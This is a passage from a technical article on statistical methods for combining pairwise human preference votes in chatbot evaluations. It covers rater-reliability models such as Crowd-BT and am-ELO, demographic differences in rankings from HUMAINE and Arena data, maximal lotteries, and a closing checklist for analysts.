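The model therefore gives A an 80% chance of being the right answer, although most raters chose B. In the next round, the first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct vote on this pair and the others get 0.2 each.

It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without an answer key, but agreement between raters provides enough information. If two raters are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, make mistakes independently, and are equally accurate whichever answer is right, then

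2 × (their agreement rate) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three raters give three agreement rates, and so three equations for their three unknown accuracies. For example, suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 66% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 54%. Accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% would produce these rates, but so would 10%, 30% and 40%, so the method also has to assume that most raters do better than chance. Two raters aren't enough, because they give only one equation for two unknowns.

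Dawid and Skene's model treats a nearly even pair and a lopsided one alike, so a rater who happens to get many close pairs can look careless. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, avoids this by combining rater reliability with Bradley–Terry scores. Each rater has a probability η of reporting the order that the Bradley–Terry model produces, and otherwise reports the reverse:

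P(rater k picks i over j) = ηₖp + (1 − ηₖ)(1 − p)

Here p is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j. An η of 1 means that the rater always reports the order correctly, 0.5 means that the votes carry no information, and 0 means that the rater always reverses the order. The analyst finds the scores and values of η that make the observed votes most likely. Since some items may have few votes, the method adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, which keeps the scores finite and all the items connected.

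Crowd-BT suits raters who occasionally click at random, while the discrimination model suits raters who miss subtle differences. For example, a rater might choose the better system 60% of the time when an ideal rater would do so 70% of the time. Crowd-BT would give this rater an η of about 0.76 and predict that they choose correctly only 75% of the time on an obvious pair, where the ideal rater is right 99% of the time. The discrimination model fits the same 60% with a discrimination of 0.5, but predicts 91% on the obvious pair. Including a few obvious pairs in the study would show which model fits better.

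### Gains from modelling discrimination

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the discrimination model to Chatbot Arena in *am-ELO*. Their method starts with rough values for every system's score and every rater's θ, and predicts each vote from them. It raises a system's score if the system won more often than predicted, weighting each vote by the rater's θ. It raises a rater's θ if that person picked the higher-scoring systems more often than predicted. It then rescales the values of θ to add up to 1, and repeats the process 2,000 times.

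The rescaling determines the direction of the ranking. Reversing the sign of every score and every θ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the votes alone can't distinguish a correct ranking with mostly sensible raters from an upside-down ranking with mostly perverse ones. Without rescaling, five runs from random starting points appear to have produced one ranking twice and its reverse three times. Making the θ values add up to a positive number amounts to assuming that most raters vote responsibly.

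The gain on real votes was small. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher predicted probability to a win than to a loss. The AUC was 0.750 when every rater had the same θ and 0.758 when each had their own, a difference about as large as the 0.007 margin of error they report for each figure. The data also came from unusually active voters. Only 42 of about 13,000 internet addresses had at least 50 votes, and keeping only those left 4,321 of the original 33,000 votes.

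The method did better in tests with deliberately corrupted votes. When Liu and colleagues randomised or reversed the votes of some raters (never more than half), am-ELO's rankings were about 30% as inconsistent as ordinary Elo rankings. The method also identified these raters with about 90% accuracy.

A similar method uses Thurstone's model and gives each rater a different amount of random variation. In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) alternate between estimating the scores and estimating the raters' accuracy. They prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a limit that depends on the amount of data. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several models of this kind. In these models, a rater with very low precision has little influence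 on the ranking because their comparisons are almost random.

Even perfect knowledge of the raters would help only modestly in the shared-ranking example. The best test gives each expert three times the weight of a lay rater and needs about 20% fewer votes than an equally weighted test to detect the preference for A. The winner stays the same because both groups prefer A. Estimating θ from the same votes would make the reduction in votes smaller.

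### Is a low-scoring rater unreliable or unusual?

The main objection to all these methods is that they measure agreement with other raters, so a minority with sound but unusual judgment will look unreliable. In the split-preferences example, suppose each rater casts enough votes on A and B for a precise estimate, and θ averages 1 across raters. The discrimination model then gives every lay rater a θ of about 1.5 and every expert a θ of about −1.0. Liu and colleagues recommend warning or excluding raters with negative values. An analyst who excluded them would lose every expert, and A's win rate would rise from 60% to 65%.

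If there were 80 experts and 20 lay raters with the same preferences, B would be ahead and the lay raters would have negative values instead, solely because the group sizes changed.

The tests with reversed votes don't answer this objection, because a sincere rater with the opposite taste produces the same votes as a vandal who reverses every choice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mainly captures discrimination and consistency with other raters. They also suggest rewarding raters in proportion to their θ, which would encourage them to guess what the majority will say.

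The objection is weaker when the minority has the same taste as everyone else but judges more accurately. In the example with three raters, the method correctly identified the 90% rater even though the other two often outvoted them. Many noisy votes average out to roughly the right ranking, and a careful rater agrees with that ranking more than anyone else does. The method fails when the majority makes the same mistake, for instance because no lay rater notices a factual error. The raters' mistakes are then no longer independent, and the model treats their agreement as accuracy.

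An analyst can look for other evidence before excluding anybody. Pairs with a checkable answer measure accuracy without relying on the majority, though they exist only for questions of fact. Repeated pairs also help, because someone with a firm minority view will rarely change their answer. The analyst can also check whether the low scorers agree with one another, but this takes a lot of data because the differences in agreement can be small. In the split-preferences example, two experts agree 52% of the time, while an expert and a lay rater agree 47%.

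### Testing whether pools have different rankings

When the organiser already knows which raters are experts, the simplest approach is to fit a separate ranking for each pool. A difference between pools takes more votes to establish than a preference within one. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of D between two pools' win rates on a pair, each pool needs about

n ≈ 5.25 / D²

decisive votes. That is about 84 votes per pool for the 25-point difference between 40% and 65%, but 2,100 for a five-point difference. Both figures assume independent votes, so they are too low if each rater casts several.

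Separate rankings will always differ a little by chance. To test the difference, the analyst can put both pools in one model and add interactions between pool and system:

log [p / (1 − p)] = (λᵢ − λⱼ) + g(dᵢ − dⱼ)

Here g is 1 for an expert and 0 for a lay rater, and dᵢ is the extra score that experts give system i. In the logistic regression used to estimate the order effect, this takes one more column, `expert`, and one command:

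`fit_pool <- update(fit, . ~ . + expert + A:expert + B:expert)`

The two interactions let the scores differ between pools, and `expert` on its own lets the order effect differ.

A significant interaction between rater expertise and system doesn't by itself show that experts have different preferences, since a difference in noise also changes win rates. But a difference in noise alone multiplies the log-odds of every comparison by the same factor. Suppose lay raters choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 55% of the time, while experts choose A over B 78% of the time. If the experts are only less noisy, their log-odds are about 3.1 times as large, so they should choose B over C about 65% of the time. If they prefer C to B instead, a difference in noise can't explain it.

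The analyst can therefore compare three models: one uses the same scores for everybody, another multiplies the experts' score differences by a single number, and the third gives experts their own scores. To fit the multiplier with ordinary regression software, the analyst can multiply the system columns in the experts' rows by each of a range of values and keep the value that fits best. With six systems, separate scores need four more parameters than the multiplier does, so the deviance should fall by more than 9.49 before the analyst concludes that the experts' ranking is different. With only two systems, the multiplier and separate scores fit equally well, so the analyst can't tell from one pair with win rates of 78% and 60% whether the experts are more precise or just like A more.

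### Sharing information between groups

Separate rankings waste data when a pool is small. Partial pooling is a compromise in which each group has its own scores, but the model pulls them towards the overall average. The pull is stronger when a group has few votes or when groups generally differ little. In a simple version, the share of a group's apparent deviation that the model keeps is

τ² / (τ² + SE²)

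where τ is the typical size of real differences between groups and SE is the standard error of the group's own estimate. Suppose that A wins 60% of votes overall, and that groups typically differ from the average by 0.3 in log-odds. If experts chose A in 12 of 30 votes, the model keeps 39% of their deviation and estimates their win rate for A at 52%. If they chose A in 120 of 300 votes, it keeps 87% and estimates 43%. So the same 40% result reverses the overall preference only when enough votes support it.

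Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used this approach in HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 chatbots by 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. The participants chatted with two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, then chose a winner or called a tie. Each model has an overall score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics:

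log [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = (λA + uA) − (λB + uB)

uA is the sum of the three adjustments for model A, divided by √3 so that three characteristics together don't count for more than one would. Ties follow Davidson's model. HUMAINE estimates τ separately for each characteristic, starting from an assumption that groups differ little. Under this assumption, one characteristic changes the win rate of a close pair by about three points on average, but strong evidence can override the assumption.

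Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Some of these differences are bound to be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have affected the age, political and ethnic comparisons about equally, and it doesn't easily explain the larger differences by age.

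When expert votes are scarce and lay votes are plentiful, it could help to learn a ranking from the lay votes and rescale it to fit the expert votes. *DIAL*, a method for calibrating model judges with human votes, includes a rule for when borrowing a ranking is better than starting from nothing. By that rule, with 20 systems and 500 expert votes, the rescaled lay ranking would beat one based only on the expert votes if it missed the experts' win rates by less than about nine points. With 5,000 expert votes, the limit falls to about three points. These figures assume the lay ranking is already precise and the pairs are fairly close.

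DIAL also combines both kinds of disagreement in one model. Each judge's scores are a shared ranking multiplied by that judge's own factor, plus a few patterns on which judges differ. The model can estimate this much because each judge supplied nearly 20,000 verdicts, more than most people will ever give.

### Choosing a target population

A study with split preferences has no overall winner until the organiser decides how much weight each rater group's votes should get. In the split-preferences example, the same votes produce different winners for different audiences.

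| Intended users | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| 5% experts, 95% lay people | 64% |
| 20% experts, 80% lay people | 60% |
| 70% experts, 30% lay people | 48% |

Each figure is an average of the experts' 40% and the lay raters' 65%, weighted by each group's share of the intended users. HUMAINE similarly averages its group adjustments, using census figures to weight each group by its share of the population, and then ranks the models on the adjusted scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an estimated 95.6% chance of being the best.

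Weighting can correct a sample with too many young people or too few experts, but it reduces precision. If 200 of 1,000 votes come from experts but the target population is 70% experts, each expert vote must count 3.5 times and each lay vote 0.375 times. The 1,000 votes then give about as much precision as 390 equally weighted votes. Recruiting raters in the right proportions is cheaper. Weighting also can't correct for a characteristic that nobody recorded, such as how often people use chatbots.

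Before seeing the votes, the organiser should decide what mix of experts and non-experts the result should represent. Otherwise, if experts prefer B, anyone who wants B to win can argue that most users are experts.

### Methods for conflicting preferences

Pooled votes can exaggerate conflict as well as hide it. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because another voter chose the opposite winner for the same pair. This figure need not reflect deep disagreement, since noisy raters who share one ranking could also produce it. If one model in a pair wins 64 of 100 decisive votes, the 36 votes against it offset 36 of the votes for it, so 72 cancel out.

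The better evidence comes from grouping votes by language. Rankings fitted to votes in one language, or one language family, separated the models much more clearly than rankings fitted to random groups of votes. Small groups tend to produce extreme scores by chance, so the comparison is convincing only if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a few rankings instead of one. They count a vote as covered if at least one ranking predicts it closely enough. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, while the single overall ranking covered 21%. This standard is too easy to meet, because a ranking with wide gaps and its reverse would together cover nearly every vote, even if people had voted at random. A fairer test would be to assign each rater to a ranking using some of their votes, then use that ranking to predict the rest.

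Maximal lotteries give each model a probability of being selected instead of a rank. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with the margin for each pair of models, which is wins minus losses, divided by wins plus losses. A lottery is maximal if the selected model wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. A model that beats all the others gets a probability of 100%. If three models beat one another in a circle by equal margins, each gets a probability of one third.

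This lottery avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption that preferences fit on one scale, but its result can depend heavily on who voted. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers choose model 1 over models 2 and 3, and model 2 over model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree, except that they choose model 3 over model 1 by 80% to 20%. If English speakers get 51% of the weight, model 1 beats both other models overall and the lottery selects it with 100% probability. If they get 49%, model 1 narrowly loses to model 3 and its probability drops to just under half.

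Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst-case win rate across groups. In this example, always choosing model 1 gives a win rate of only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. Choosing model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third guarantees a win rate of at least 40% in either group against any rival. An adjustable setting determines how far the group proportions can shift, from no change to all the weight on one group.

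One test of robust lotteries used votes about 15 of the models in HUMAINE, grouped by the raters' ethnicity. On held-out votes, robust lotteries raised the win rate for the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly for the best-served. On Arena votes grouped by language, the ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread its choices over Gemini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The gap between win rates on the votes used for fitting and on new votes also fell from about six points to two.

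The evidence of conflict between particular groups is weaker. The Arena pair with the most disagreement was Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4, which English speakers judged differently from Chinese, Polish and Russian speakers. But the Chinese speakers' preference was based on only five votes. If all Chinese speakers had shared a 60% preference for Opus, a majority of five votes would still have gone to Gemini almost a third of the time. The smallest ethnic group in the HUMAINE analysis cast 1,392 votes across 105 possible pairs, or about 13 per pair.

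A robust lottery is most useful to an organisation that can offer several models but doesn't know which group a user belongs to. If it does know, it can give each group the model that group prefers.

### Ties and order effects for individual raters

If a model uses one tie threshold for everybody, a rater's habit of calling ties can make the systems look closer than they are. Cattelan describes models in which the threshold depends on the rater's characteristics or varies at random between raters. Other models assume hidden classes of raters, each with its own thresholds and scores. HUMAINE uses the same tie parameter for all ages, although its tie rate for the overall winner rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. A difference that small would hardly affect the scores.

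Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, point out a similar problem with position bias: Crowd-BT gives someone who mostly picks one side an η near 0.5 and so ignores their votes. Their alternative, factorBT, assumes that rater k judges quality with probability qₖ and otherwise responds to irrelevant features:

P(rater k picks i over j) = qₖp + (1 − qₖ)bₖ

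Here p is the Bradley–Terry probability and bₖ is the chance that this rater would pick i because of its position or another feature, such as the page's design. The model can then use the votes that reflect quality.

The researchers tested FactorBT on 13,856 judgments by 624 crowdworkers about which of two passages was harder to read. It ranked the passages more accurately than the other methods did, and it remained stable when the researchers added an equal number of artificial workers who always chose the first passage. But in a comparison of search engines, Crowd-BT was more stable than FactorBT when half the artificial workers favoured the left side and half favoured one company's pages.

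*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) describes a model that gives each rater a fixed position effect, and a test that limits the share of raters wrongly labelled as biased. Bugakova and colleagues object that removing the raters labelled as biased also discards their good votes, since some people choose by position only when they are tired or confused.

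The number of votes per rater limits all these refinements. Suppose a rater judges 20 pairs on which an average rater would split 70 to 30. Even if the systems' scores are known, the standard error of that rater's θ is about 0.58, so an average rater could get any value from −0.1 to 2.1. The rater's share of votes for the first output could also range from 28% to 72% without any order effect. Pairs with a 90 to 10 split are better for assessing raters because they reduce the standard error of θ to about 0.34, but they provide little information about closely matched systems.

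If the true standard deviation of θ between raters is 0.3, partial pooling would shrink an estimate of 2.0 from those 20 votes to about 1.2. Most raters then get nearly the same weight, and the result is close to ordinary Bradley–Terry. In a typical study, there are only enough votes to estimate one discrimination, one tie threshold and one order effect per pool.

### A sequence of checks

1. Before looking at the votes, write down whose preferences the study should measure and the share of each group in that population.
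2. Count the votes per rater and per pool. List each rater's tie rate and how often they picked the first output, and look for extreme values.
3. Calculate every pair's win rate separately for each pool, with confidence intervals from resampling whole raters.
4. Fit the three models: shared scores, shared scores with a multiplier for experts, and separate scores. Leave out some raters from each pool and see which model best predicts their votes.
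5. If shared scores with a multiplier predict best, use one ranking and give the more consistent pool more weight. Check that the unweighted votes produce the same order, and investigate if they don't.
6. If separate scores predict best, publish a ranking for each pool and one weighted to the target population. Use partial pooling for small pools, and don't weight individuals by their agreement with the majority.
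7. Before excluding a rater with a low or negative θ, check their repeated pairs, their answers to questions of fact and the pool they came from. If most of the low scorers are experts, go back to step 4.
8. Run the analysis with and without the excluded raters, and report both results if the winner changes.
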